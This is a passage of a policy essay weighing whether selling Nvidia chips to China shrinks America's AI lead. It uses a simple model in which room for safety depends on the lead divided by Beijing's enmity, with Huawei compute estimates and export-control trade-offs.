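It is harder to say how many months that is worth. If a frontier lab's computing power doubles every six months, an invented but not absurd figure, doubling a Chinese lab's supply would move the lab forward by at most six months. The real gain would be smaller, because the lab also needs data, methods and engineers. Sales that took three months off a nine-month lead would reduce American safety in the table from 0.75 to 0.5.

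Huang's answer is that banning chip sales to China builds up Huawei, so China ends up closer in the long run. That could happen, but it would take years. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce about 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia and considers it unlikely to catch up by 2030. One reason is its limited supply of fast memory. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much as its whole domestic supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. If the next few years are the dangerous ones, selling chips to China shrinks the US lead when it is most useful. Huang has a stronger case if the important period is the 2030s.

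Huang could make a better argument from enmity, the *e* in the formula. Safety depends on *D*/*e*, and as long as the leader wants to win, the enmity that matters is how much the follower, Beijing, would mind a safe American victory. If trade and contact between researchers made Beijing mind less, American developers could choose more safety even with a shorter lead. Sales that cut the lead from nine months to six would leave safety in the table unchanged if they also lowered enmity from 0.5 to about 0.33.

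Nobody has measured enmity, and there is little sign that chip sales reduce it. Beijing held back purchases of the H200 even after Washington allowed them. Some American talk probably increases enmity. Katzke and Futerman say China has reason to fear an American victory, and cite Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, in which he wanted democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority". Export controls could also raise enmity. If they lengthened America's lead by half but also raised Beijing's enmity by half, American developers would have no more room for safety than before.
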